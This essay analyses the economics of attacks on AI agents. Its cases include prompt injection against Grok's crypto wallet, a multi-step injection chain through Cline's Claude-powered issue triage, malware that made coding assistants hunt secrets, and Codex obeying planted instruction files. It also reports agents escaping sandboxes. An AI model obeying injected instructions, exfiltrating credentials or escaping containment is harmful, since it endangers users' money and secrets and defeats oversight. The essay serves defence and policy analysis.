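The strongest reason to doubt the Grok explanation is how the first theft worked. Grok's post moved money from Grok's wallet because Bankr matched each wallet to an X account. The same method would not have given access to 14 wallets belonging to other people unless Bankr had a second, more serious flaw. Another reason for doubt is that Bankr had just restored its block on Grok.

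In its June review, QuillAudits listed the $170,000 loss among thefts caused by compromised keys, but it published no evidence for this. Bankr does not appear to have released a full investigation. Based on what is known, stolen keys are the more likely cause, which would make the second theft a conventional attack, but it is unclear how the attacker might have obtained them.

### What else a skilled thief could steal

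Even if both thefts had involved prompt injection, the technique would have accounted for less than 1% of the cryptocurrency stolen in May. Conventional attacks brought in far more, and some required little originality.

At THORChain, a network for exchanging cryptocurrencies, the attacker added a computer to the group that jointly approves payments. Each round of approvals leaked a little of the shared private key, and after two days he had enough to reconstruct it and took $10.7 million. The attack suits a work-averse attacker because the method was ready-made. QuillAudits notes that a public security notice had described this exact attack in 2023, but THORChain had not updated the faulty software.

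Another theft required only one badly protected computer. The Defiant's *Humanity Protocol Traces $36M Hack to Single Malware-Infected Machine* describes how malware on a developer's computer gave an attacker seven private keys that the computer had backed up by accident.

The two largest thefts of the spring hit Drift and Kelp, both in decentralised finance (DeFi), which uses programs on a blockchain to handle trading and lending without a bank. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits such programs, says Kelp's own programs worked correctly. The failure seems to have been in the systems around a bridge, which moves assets between blockchains. QuillAudits says Drift's attackers also got in through the infrastructure around its programs.

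The table also includes two thefts from outside that period. Anthropic describes how an attacker exploited a rounding error at the trading service Balancer, and Fortune (2026) reports thefts from owners of Coldcard, a device that stores bitcoin keys offline.

| Victim | When | Amount taken | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelp | April 2026 | $292 million | Systems around a bridge |
| Drift | April 2026 | $280 million | Surrounding infrastructure |
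| Balancer | November 2025 | Over $120 million | Rounding error |
| Coldcard owners | Reported August 2026 | Nearly $116 million | Flaw in the device's software |
| Humanity Protocol | Reported June 2026 | $36 million | Malware on a developer's computer |
| THORChain | May 2026 | $10.7 million | Leaked key |
| Grok's wallet | May 2026 | About $175,000 | Prompt injection and a missing check |
| 14 Bankr wallets | May 2026 | At least $170,000 | Disputed, probably stolen keys |

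The Kelp theft was worth nearly 1,700 times as much as the theft from Grok. But very large thefts are unusual. Halborn (2026), another security company, counted 14 DeFi thefts of more than $1 million in April, worth over $630 million in total. The 12 besides Kelp and Drift averaged about $5 million. That is still almost 30 times the value of Grok's tokens, but Halborn's list leaves out smaller thefts and failed attempts.

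A thief also has to consider how long each crime takes and how likely it is to work. Suppose that five people spent six months preparing the Kelp theft, or 130 weeks of work. About $75 million of the $292 million ended up frozen, which left $217 million. If the plan had a 1% chance of success, each week of work was worth about $16,700. Suppose also that the attack on Grok took one person a week and had a 50% chance of success. With 20% of the tokens' value left at the end, that week was worth about $17,500.

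On those invented assumptions, the two crimes pay about the same for the time spent. If the Kelp plan had a 5% chance of success, it would pay almost five times as much. A skilled team also can't fill six months with thefts like the one from Grok unless it keeps finding wallets with a large balance and the same missing check. Going after a bridge or a leaked key is probably a better use of its time.

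Large cryptocurrency thefts may not be a realistic alternative for an ordinary criminal. Fortune notes that investigators have often attributed them to state-backed groups from North Korea or Russia, which have time, training and little fear of arrest. For someone who can write a clever post but can't break into a cryptocurrency bridge, it is fairer to compare the attack on Grok with crimes he could commit. The stolen logins in the opening example earned $1,000, and even a 20% share of Grok's tokens would have been worth about 35 times as much.

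Such a person has good reason to look for another wallet like Grok's. QuillAudits, which sells audits to the owners of AI agents, counts 250,000 agents operating on blockchains and says they manage about 30% of the money in the largest DeFi pools. Its count does not show how many accept instructions from strangers. If only one in 10,000 did so and also controlled a wallet holding a lot of money, there would be 25 targets, enough to support a few opportunists but probably not a large criminal trade.

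## Coding agents that hold credentials

Few agents control a wallet like Grok's, but coding agents, which write and run programs for developers, routinely use credentials. An agent may use one token to read a company's code, another to rent computers in the cloud, and a third to release software to the public. A thief can profit from these tokens even if the agent has no money and its model is of no use to him.

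### A market that already exists

Unlike copied models or memorised text, credentials already have buyers and uses, and a buyer can test a cloud key in seconds. *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software*, by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, lists the usual ways to make money from such access: stealing code, extorting victims, partnering with ransomware gangs, and mining cryptocurrency. Reselling access to models is a newer way. Criminals can collect most of this income in cryptocurrency, without money mules.

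One developer's computer can hold many credentials. The Stack describes malware, linked to a code-editor add-on called Nx Console, that looked for GitHub and cloud tokens, private keys, and the contents of the password manager 1Password if it was unlocked.

Criminals can rent infostealers for this kind of theft. This malware searches a computer for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to the attacker. One infostealer, Atomic Stealer, rents for $500 to $1,000 a month, according to Secure Blink. That is roughly three to seven times the starting price of the prompt-injection tools that Proofpoint found on criminal forums, probably because criminals can earn the rent back more easily with an infostealer.

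*New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports Symantec's warning that new versions of the Aoki infostealer can steal keys and tokens for several coding assistants, including Claude and Gemini. Aoki takes these much as it would take a password, without attacking a model.

### From a public issue to a bad release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant whose developers keep its code on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue there, a public note that usually reports a fault. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up an automated job in which Claude read and sorted each new issue. They also let Claude run commands on the temporary computer that GitHub supplied for the job. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) concedes that this effectively let every GitHub user run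 commands there.

The job could read Cline's code but not change it, and it had none of the tokens needed to publish a release. An attacker had to get from this job to one that had them.

| Step | Permission that allowed it | What the attacker could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Write instructions in an issue's title | Any GitHub user could open an issue | Put text in front of Claude |
| Get Claude to install a package | Claude could run commands | Run code on the temporary computer |
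| Replace files in a shared store | All the project's automated jobs could use the store | Put code into the nightly release job |
| Wait for the nightly release | That job held publishing tokens | Copy the tokens |
| Publish a new version | The token proved the right to publish | Reach everyone who installed that version |

The shared store, called a cache, keeps jobs from having to download the same files every night. GitHub deletes files from a cache that grows beyond 10 gigabytes. As Willison explains, an attacker could fill the cache with junk to make GitHub delete the genuine files, then save tampered ones under the names the release job expected. Only the second step, where Claude follows a stranger's instructions, is an attack on the model. The remaining steps would work the same if the attacker had got into the first job another way.

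The release job held tokens for npm, the public library where developers get JavaScript programs, and for two marketplaces that distribute Cline's editor extension. Khan (2026), the security researcher who found the flaw, estimated in *Clinejection* that an attacker could have sent malware to millions of developers.

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing about it until he published his findings on 9 February. Cline then removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but somebody deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. The page the developers used to check their work showed no active tokens. On 17 February an outsider used the exposed token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which stayed up for about eight hours.

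Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, traced the break-in to an issue that somebody opened on 28 January. The same person closed it about five minutes later and retitled it "user error". The method closely matched one that Khan had been testing on a copy of Cline's code that he had left public, so the attacker probably didn't have to do the hardest part of the work. The link between this issue and the February release is an inference, though a strong one. Rizwan does not identify who used the token.

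### What the Cline attacker gained

The altered version contained one extra instruction, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI assistant that people run on their own computers. The program itself was identical to the previous release. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that the security company StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads and that Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline said the attacker took no user data. The Hacker News (2026) reported that another security company, Endor Labs, rated the overall impact as low, partly because the altered version did not start OpenClaw's background service.

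The attacker is therefore not known to have made any money. Bargury thinks the attacker was hunting for bug bounties. The day before the Cline issue appeared, the same account attacked a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for people to probe. The attacker's restraint also fits this explanation. If he copied all three tokens in late January, he had more than a week to send malware through the editor extension, but Cline's later audit found no unauthorised version of it.

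A thief in his position could have made $9,000 if one download in 20 had reached a computer with a credential worth stealing (automated systems account for many downloads) and each of those 200 computers had brought in $50 after cash-out. That is $10,000 in income minus $1,000 for a month's use of an infostealer. With only a quarter of that income, he would still have made $1,500, more than the $1,000 from the stolen logins in the opening example. These figures leave out his labour, but copying a published method takes little work.

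### Malware that asked for the victim's assistant

The attack on Nx, a tool for building software, was a real theft on a much larger scale. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* explains how the attacker got in. An automated job checked the titles of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and inserted each title into a command without cleaning it first. The attacker wrote commands in a title, and the job ran them. He used this access to steal Nx's npm token, and on 26 August 2025 he published malicious versions of Nx that stayed up for four hours. No model was involved up to this point.

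The malware collected tokens with ordinary code. It then looked for Claude, Gemini or Amazon's Q on the victim's computer and told any it found to search for files that might contain secrets. Unlike in the Cline attack, the malware already had the victim's permissions and could start the assistant as the victim would. The attacker also switched off the checks that normally require a person to approve an assistant's actions.

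*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, used data from more than a thousand cases to measure how much the assistants helped the attacker. About half of the victims had an assistant installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received, and default limits on which folders Gemini could read blocked almost a quarter of the requests to it. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files. Overall, the assistants helped the attacker take data in under a quarter of cases.

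Those cases exposed more than 20,000 files, in which Wiz found fewer than 100 different working secrets, while the attack as a whole leaked over 2,000. *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, by the security company Safety, also found that the AI part often failed. The attacker used at least three versions of the instructions, one of which falsely described the search as an authorised security test and led to more refusals.

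Adding the assistants took the attacker very little effort, so even a poor result may have been worthwhile. Most of the harm came from the GitHub tokens that ordinary code had collected. The attacker used these tokens to make more than 6,700 private code repositories public, through at least 480 compromised accounts. A repository is the folder that holds a project's code, and many of the exposed repositories contained further credentials.

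Nobody has published an estimate of what the attacker earned. He had the malware post stolen secrets on the victims' GitHub accounts, where anyone could take them. Wiz thinks he did this to avoid renting a server that investigators could trace. He accepted a lower value for the goods (V in the profit formula) in return for a lower fixed cost (F) and a lower expected penalty (L).

Nx and Cline have since replaced their long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular automated job. Researchers at Bloom Security found a weakness in this system, according to *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026).

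### Password stealers for OpenClaw users

OpenClaw's users can extend it with add-ons called skills. In early 2026 the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the main marketplace, and found that 341 were malicious, according to The Hacker News (2026). For 335 of these, the documentation listed another program as a prerequisite, and installing that program led to Atomic Stealer.

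Unit 42 warns that a malicious skill gets all of the agent's authority, including its access to files and to accounts where the user is already logged in. The thieves behind the 335 skills did not need this authority, because once a user had run the infostealer, it could search the computer without using OpenClaw. A fake video player would have worked the same way, but OpenClaw was new and popular, and its users expected to install things.

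Any GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub, according to VPN Central's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. The article also gives a later count of 1,184 malicious skills from only 12 accounts. One account had uploaded 677 of them, so the number of malicious skills is a poor guide to how many criminals were involved.

The trick has spread. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied existing skills and later added code that steals credentials. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads, though some may predate the malicious code. In November 2026, Gizchina's *Fake Claude Code Plugins Are Stealing Passwords and GitHub Credentials* reported similar fakes for Anthropic's coding agent.

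### Larger thefts in late 2026

Several cases reported between September and November 2026 involved coding tools or the credentials around them.

| Case | Known scale | Part played by a model |
|---|---|---|
| wfx-loot, stolen GitHub accounts | Malware ran in over 1,800 repositories | None |
| Tampered Claude Code extension | At most 5,000 users of the editor Cursor | None |
| Tampered Tensorlake package | Detected after 11 minutes | None |
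| Unnamed software company | About 100 internal repositories | Assistant recommended poisoned software |
| Instruction file for OpenAI's Codex | One known computer, attack blocked | Codex was meant to install malware |

The wfx-loot attacker started with stolen GitHub credentials. According to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026), he used 4,837 accounts to test whether he could change the code in 61,764 repositories. He then planted a script that copied cloud credentials and tokens for AI tools, and usually removed it within a minute. In more than 100 repositories, he hid it in files left by an earlier campaign, GhostAction. The security company Aikido thinks different people ran the two campaigns. The second attacker may have bought credentials from the first, or both may have found the same badly protected accounts.

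The tampered Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours on 29 October. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) explains that the extension tried to give the attacker a way to log in to the developer's computer. It also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like credentials. The attacker could use these names to tell which computers were worth returning to. Herley's targeted attackers have trouble finding this kind of sign, but the malware collected it automatically.

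Tensorlake sells a platform that isolates AI agents so they can't damage anything outside it. The attacker tampered with the package that developers install to use the platform, and the malware ran during installation, outside the isolated area. The package averages about 12,000 downloads a week, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). At that rate, only about 13 people or automated systems would have downloaded the tampered version before researchers noticed it.

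The model may have mattered more in the attack on the unnamed company. The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026) summarises the account by Google's Mandiant division. An attacker took over a developer's active session with a coding assistant. The assistant recommended software that the attacker had poisoned, and somebody accepted the recommendation. The attacker then installed an infostealer, took GitHub tokens, and released a worm that copied secrets and the company's product source code. Mandiant's public account does not explain how the attacker took over the session, which may have involved prompt injection or just a stolen password.

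The Codex case is clearly prompt injection. Developers often put a file of instructions for coding agents in a project's folder. The company Forever Security found one on a customer's computer that looked like dull engineering guidelines but contained an instruction to install a malicious package. Websites can save files to a computer's Downloads folder without permission, and Codex follows instructions there if the user has worked in that folder before. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Codex followed the instructions in more than 90% of Forever Security's tests, most of which used a harmless stand-in for the malware.

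By comparison, closed commercial models followed hidden web instructions in only 0.6% of the runs by Khodayari and colleagues. The rates probably differ because Codex is designed to follow this kind of file. Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers had to write a different file, which made it send the user's login token to their server about half the time. Forever Security has a product to promote, since its own software had blocked the original attack, and it didn't know how the file had reached the customer's computer. The package came from a criminal campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. Codex gave the attacker another way to deliver malware that he could have spread without it.

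### Would these thefts have happened without AI?

Most of these attacks would probably happen even without coding agents. The wfx-loot attacker, for example, did not need a model. They are supply-chain attacks, in which a criminal reaches victims through software they already trust, and such attacks are older than coding agents. Thoughtworks gives the example of SolarWinds in 2020, when one trusted update exposed thousands of customers. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) counted more than 500 npm packages hit by three campaigns in 2025, including the one against Nx.

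The Cline attack is harder to dismiss, because without Claude the January issue would have been a few lines of odd text on a public page. Taking Claude out of Cline's automated job would have protected Cline, but the attacker would probably have soon attacked another project. He had tried to get into New Relic's test project by hiding commands in the name of a branch (a separate working copy of the code), and that attack involved no model.

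The attacker could also have looked for an exposed token. Researchers at Wiz found more than 100 publishing tokens inside extensions for code editors, according to Phoenix Security (2026). The extensions had 85,000 installations in total, and anyone who found the tokens could have sent those users a malicious update. A criminal with such a token has no reason to write a prompt injection, fill a cache with junk and wait for a nightly release.

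Criminals seem to use a model when that takes the least work. The person behind Miasma, a worm that spreads through code repositories, wanted coding tools to run a malicious file whenever a developer opened an infected project. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* shows that he used a different trigger for each tool to launch the same malware. Claude Code and Gemini's command-line tool can run a command automatically at the start of a session, so he used that feature and didn't have to persuade a model. For Cursor, he wrote an instruction asking its assistant to run the file.

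The objection does leave out one difference between Nx and Cline. In both cases, a job with too much access read a title written by a stranger. Nx's developers could have fixed theirs with the routine precaution of treating the title purely as text. That fix wasn't available to Cline's developers, because Claude had to interpret the title to do its task, so they could only limit what Claude could do afterwards. Each new agent that reads strangers' text and can run commands therefore adds a possible way in for criminals, even if they currently have easier ones.

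Investigators could measure how much this matters by comparing projects that let such agents run commands with similar projects that don't. If both groups lose credentials at the same rate, agents have only changed how thieves steal them. A higher rate among projects with agents would suggest that some thefts would not have happened without the agents.

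## What would change the attacker's calculation

Most thieves who targeted coding agents wanted credentials, which they could also have stolen in older ways. An agent that can pay for things is a more direct target, and since 2025 card networks, AI companies and cryptocurrency firms have been building payment systems for such agents. Whether criminals attack these agents depends on the terms of the profit formula, N(p·c·V − m) − F − L. Several of these terms are changing, and some of the changes help older kinds of crime more than attacks on models.

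### How much money agents can spend

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which summarises research Visa funded, distinguishes shopping from payments between programs. An agent that books a flight for its owner spends an ordinary amount, usually by card. A program that buys data from another program usually pays well under a dollar, and a fixed card fee would cost more than the purchase. Most of these small payments therefore use stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to keep the same value as a currency such as the dollar.

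*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes four new payment schemes. Google's AP2 checks that a user authorised an agent's purchase. ACP, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, lets people buy from shops inside a conversation with an assistant. MPP, from Stripe and Tempo, handles payments between machines. The most widely used scheme, x402, was started by Coinbase and builds payment into a web request. A program asks a server for something, and the server replies with a price. The program repeats its request with a signed authorisation, and an intermediary submits the transfer to a blockchain.

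AP2 has built-in limits. According to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*, the user signs a digital "mandate" that states what the agent may do, under what conditions and up to what amount. With x402, no person approves each payment, so an agent can spend everything in its wallet unless the owner has set a cap.

x402 is the easiest scheme to measure because blockchain payments are public, but counts still vary widely depending on what the analyst excludes.

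| What the count includes | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| All x402 payments found by TRM Labs | May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million |
| The same, without self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with few buyers | May 2025 to September 2026 | $25.6 million |
| The part that appears to come from agents | May 2025 to September 2026 | $0.15–1.9 million |
| Visa's count, without sham trades and tests | May 2025 to April 2026 | $15.0 million |

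Hodge works for TRM Labs, which analyses blockchain transactions. He had to estimate the agents' share because a simple script leaves the same record as an agent. His looser test accepted any payer whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size, and it gave an estimate of 7.5% of the filtered total. His stricter test also required months of activity, plus either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller, and it gave 0.6%. He acknowledges that both tests would miss an agent that buys the same thing from one service every time.

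Hodge puts agents' spending at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which fits the stricter test. The looser test gives about $120,000 a month. A thief who diverted 1% of the money would get at most $110 a month on the strict estimate and about $1,200 on the loose one. The strict figure is less than the cheapest injection tool costs to rent.

The individual payments are tiny. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) reports figures from Chainalysis, another blockchain analysis company, showing that 87% of x402 payments on the largest network were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. Agents mostly bought answers from language models. Monthly volume has also fallen, by 77% from a peak of $5.15 million in November 2025, according to CryptoSlate. Headlines can exaggerate the volume too. a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* describes a 30-day period in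 which the reported total of $24 million fell to $1.6 million after an analyst removed wallets that traded with themselves. The publisher invests in cryptocurrency companies and has no obvious reason to understate the figure.

Card payments could be worth far more to a thief. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Sees Agentic Commerce Growth Despite Travel Headwinds* quotes Mastercard's chief executive as saying in April 2026 that "nearly all Mastercards" could now be used with Agent Pay, the company's system for purchases by agents. Few people seem to use it. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that on the company's third-quarter results call he said the market was in its "early days", with volumes rising every week but not yet significant.

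Visa's forecasts have run ahead of its results. In December 2025 Visa counted "hundreds" of completed purchases by agents and predicted that millions of consumers would buy things through agents by the 2026 holiday season. In November 2026 its programme included more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets but was still testing such payments (Visa, 2026). Customers may be slower than card issuers to adopt them. In a Visa survey published that September, 72% of American consumers had used an AI assistant but only 23% trusted one to handle payments.

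These volumes understate what a thief could take, because an agent may be able to reach much more money than it normally spends. Grok's wallet held about $175,000 when the attacker emptied it. All the agents that pass TRM's strict test, spending $11,000 a month between them, would take nearly 16 months to spend that much. If a household lets an agent buy $80 of groceries a week on a card with a $5,000 limit and no separate cap, a thief could take up to $5,000.

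### Which payments a thief can keep

A bank may reverse a card charge that the cardholder disputes, but no bank can reverse a blockchain transfer, so a thief would rather have the transfer. x402 payments are especially convenient for him because 99.6% of their value moves in a single dollar stablecoin, USDC. He doesn't have to find a buyer for an obscure token, as Grok's attacker did.

The difference matters less for small sums. A person who values her time at $25 an hour and needs five minutes to dispute a charge spends about $2 worth of time to recover $3. Many victims of the fake licence page would probably not dispute the charge even if they noticed it, but almost anybody would dispute a charge of $300. A thief who raises his price therefore keeps a smaller share of his takings, although he may still make more money. If banks reversed nine out of ten $300 payments, he would keep an average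 of $30 per payment, ten times what he gets from a $3 payment that nobody disputes.

Agents also make disputes harder to judge. The usual rules are written for one clear order by one person, and Visa says there is no settled way to unwind a payment that has passed through several agents. Agents' honest mistakes add to the difficulty. When Visa tested 22 models on shopping tasks, 42.8% of the runs failed, and 54% of those failures still ended in a purchase. This means that in about 23% of all runs, the model bought something unsuitable or bought without finding out what the customer needed. Someone who finds an unfamiliar software licence on her statement may reasonably assume that her assistant made a mistake, and not suspect a crime.

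The expected penalty, L, may be falling for thefts of this size. Hodge points out that registering an agent's owner is voluntary and that most owners don't register. Agents' payments are also below nearly all the thresholds for review, and there are more of them than the checks were designed to handle. A large theft still attracts investigators. For example, the token's community traced Grok's attacker.

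### When attempts cost almost nothing

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version of the profit formula, in which an attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the attack. A program with a thousand users may take nearly as long to study as one with a million, so human attackers leave the less popular one alone. The researchers tested whether a language model could study programs cheaply enough to change that.

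Researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported flaws in 54. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 19 were real, three of them serious. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, not counting the hours spent checking. Companies with millions of users pay an average of $501 for reports of this kind of flaw. A flaw in an extension with a few hundred users is presumably worth much less to anyone, and the researchers thought the attack would lose money at 2025 prices.

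Another experiment covered what a criminal does after inserting code into a bank's web page. The researchers told a model to wire $500 from a logged-in account. It navigated the menus and forms with 11 clicks and seven text entries, at a cost of about $3. The attempt would have failed against the real bank because the bank asks for a second confirmation before the first payment to a new recipient.

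The researchers also searched half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. A language model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a standard search tool, but it cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the tool. By the researchers' figures, the extra spending was worthwhile if a password was worth more than 40 cents. A more expensive model worked out from one employee's messages that he was having an affair, which a blackmailer could use. Running that model on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

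Carlini and colleagues conceded that some of these attacks were still too expensive to run widely, but expected falling prices to change that. A small model released about a year after GPT-4 found passwords more accurately than GPT-4 did, at less than a hundredth of the price. A hundredfold drop in price would cut the cost of the extension search from $270 to $2.70. The card thefts that Gambit Security investigated in 2026 suggest some attacks have already become cheap enough.

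Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) conclude in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that an attacking agent doesn't need to be an expert, because an attacker who can try thousands of targets for almost nothing can profit even if most attempts fail. The arithmetic supports this. An attempt is profitable if p·c·V is greater than m. If a success leaves the criminal with $100 and each attempt costs $50 in labour, more than half the attempts must succeed. If an agent makes each attempt for 50 cents, one success in 200 covers the cost.

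Their paper makes an argument without measuring what any criminal earns, and it contains little about competition. Once attempts cost 50 cents, other criminals can make them too, and Florêncio and Herley's hundred attackers share the same few victims. Thousands of similar attempts also give defenders many chances to recognise the pattern.

Almost all of this evidence concerns conventional attacks that a model helps to carry out. Automation does less for someone who hides instructions on a web page, because each extra visit already costs him almost nothing and he lacks visitors. But he could use automation to find better wording. If a test costs ten cents, he could try 100 versions of his hidden text on 26 models for $260 before publishing, and p might rise considerably.

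### One model behind many products

Many companies build their products on the same few commercial models. An attacker who finds wording that makes one of these models disobey its user may be able to use it against every product built on that model, much as one exploit works on every computer with the same version of a program. Suppose the wording costs $6,000 to develop and earns $500 from each product it works on. The attacker would lose $5,500 if it worked on only one product but make $14,000 if it worked on 40.

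The attacker's wording is unlikely to work on all 40 products, because they share a model but not the software around it. One may remove hidden text from web pages, another may have no way to make payments, and a third may ask the user before paying. If the wording earns money from only ten of them, he loses $1,000. Zscaler's test on 26 models doesn't settle how well such wording carries over between products, because it varied the model and kept the surrounding software the same. Testing one model inside 26 real products would give better evidence.

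Agents share ordinary software as well. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, cites a study that found 19 flaws in 11 of the frameworks developers use to build agents. Each flaw could let an attacker run their own code. A criminal could use the same flaw against many products without having to manipulate a model.

When many products share a model, its owner can also fix them all at once. People install updates to ordinary programs slowly, so the work-averse attacker can keep using one exploit for years. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every customer on the same day. The attacker's wording may therefore soon stop working, and he does best to use it on many targets quickly, before anyone reports it. Copies of open-weight models are an exception, because nobody can force their users to update.

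### Cheaper conventional crime

An attack on a model also has to be more worthwhile than the attacker's best alternative, and AI is making that alternative easier. Carlini and colleagues started with the access an intruder would have to the servers of five test websites, and told Claude to make each site record the password of everyone who logged in. The sites used different software and four programming languages, so a criminal would normally have had to write separate code for each. Claude made the change correctly on all five and failed only to restart one of them.

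AI can also undo improvements in conventional defences. Criminals used to steal cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to a website, and use them on their own computers. Browsers and websites now make this difficult. But a criminal who controls the victim's computer can have a model use the account from there, without moving the cookie. When the researchers tried this with a Facebook test account, the model read messages, viewed pictures and sent a message.

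Some defences may work better. Mastercard wants agents to pay with tokens, which replace the card number and which it can link to an authorised agent. If shops stored only these tokens, thieves who copied their records would have much less to sell. Recorded Future counted fewer stolen card records for sale in 2025 than in 2024, but criminals still had plenty. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to run attacking agents against their own systems in closed test environments, to find flaws before attackers do. But the researchers still expect AI to help attackers more than defenders.

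The stolen logins in the opening example earned $1,000 at 50 cents an attempt. If AI halves the cost per attempt, the profit rises to $1,250, and an attack on a model has to earn more to compete. If better login checks halve the success rate instead, the profit falls to zero. With both changes, the profit is $250, and a criminal might start looking for other targets. A bank that improves its login checks could therefore unintentionally push some thieves towards attacking agents. Even so, it would make sense for the bank to improve those checks and watch its agents more closely.

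### Changing one number at a time

The web page with the $3 licence needed 32,500 agent visits to recover a $150 tool rental, assuming that 1% of the agents could pay, 4 in 26 of those complied, and the criminal kept all the money. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Change | Agent visits needed |
|---|---|
| None | 32,500 |
| Each payment is $300 | 325 |
| 10% of visiting agents can pay | 3,250 |
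| Banks reverse half the payments | 65,000 |
| Only 1% of agents able to pay comply | 500,000 |

A larger payment would help the criminal most. At $300 per payment, he would need about 2,500 visits to match the $1,000 from the stolen logins as well, compared with about 250,000 at $3. The figure of 325 visits is only an average, though. He would expect half a payment from that many visits, and about 60% of the time he would get nothing.

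Making models harder to fool helps the defender most in this table, but the criminal can cancel the last row's entire effect by charging $46 instead of $3, if the agents still pay. Nobody knows how high a price they would accept. Zscaler's test agent had no spending limit and saw only one price, so the test cannot show whether a model that pays $3 for a licence would refuse to pay $46. The terms also affect one another, because a higher price leads to more disputes and more requests for approval.

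### Caps, approval and liability

A spending cap limits V directly. If agents could spend no more than $1 at a time, the licence scammer would need 97,500 visits. He might get around a per-payment limit by charging the same agent several times, so a useful cap also limits the daily total. A cap does not help protect an agent that holds passwords or cloud keys, because that agent's value to an attacker depends little on how much it can spend.

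Asking the owner to approve each payment lowers p but takes up her time. CryptoSlate estimates that an approval costs 3 to 10 cents at $25 an hour, or about 4 to 14 seconds. That is very little for a $300 purchase, but more than the price of a one-cent query. The obvious compromise is to require approval only above a certain sum. If owners had to approve a $300 payment and nine in ten refused, the scammer would need 3,250 visits instead of 325. Payments below the threshold would still go through without approval, which is a reason to keep it low.

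Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. Most agents that read documentation don't need to pay anyone. If one visiting agent in 1,000 could pay, rather than one in 100, the scammer would need 325,000 visits. The same rule would have protected Cline, whose issue-sorting job needed to read and label issues but not to run commands.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, argues for controls of this kind. It recommends that developers treat the model as untrustworthy and have separate software check every action the model requests against fixed rules. Training a model to resist trickery can help, but attackers have kept finding ways past it. A rule that blocks payments to unknown recipients still applies when the model has been fooled.

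They examined eleven attacks on real products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and the coding agent Devin. In all eleven, private information could flow somewhere it should not have. In at least six, the agent had more access than it needed. One of these was an attack on Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out of the computer. Its developers had exempted ping, a command that tests whether another computer is reachable. Instructions hidden in a file could make the agent read secret keys and include them in the address it gave to ping. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server.

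The researchers "postulate" that three measures would eliminate "a large fraction" of attacks: separating instructions from data, limiting access with rules that a program can verify, and tracking where information goes. They give no percentage, and one can't be estimated from their eleven cases, which were chosen as illustrations. Each measure also depends on solving open problems. To track information, for instance, software has to label it by source. Because a model mixes everything it reads, its answer has to carry all the labels, and soon everything the agent produces is labeled both secret and untrusted.

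Software controls can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The paper traces this to a shared service for downloading software packages. OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct connections to the internet, but the service would make requests for them. The researchers see the incident as a reason to build the barriers properly, but it could equally be evidence that doing so is hard even for a company with OpenAI's resources.

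Imperfect barriers may be enough to deter an ordinary criminal, because they only need to be more trouble than using a stolen password. In the Bankr case, a rule that text from a stranger's post can never authorise a payment would have protected the money, however cleverly the attacker disguised the text.

Liability rules work less directly, by determining who has a reason to install these controls. In *The next generation of commerce*, American Express promises to protect eligible customers in future from charges caused by a registered agent's errors, if the agent has sent it a record of what the customer authorised. A card company that pays for such errors has good reason to demand caps and turn away dubious sellers, which would reduce both V and c, though its customers have a little less reason to be careful.

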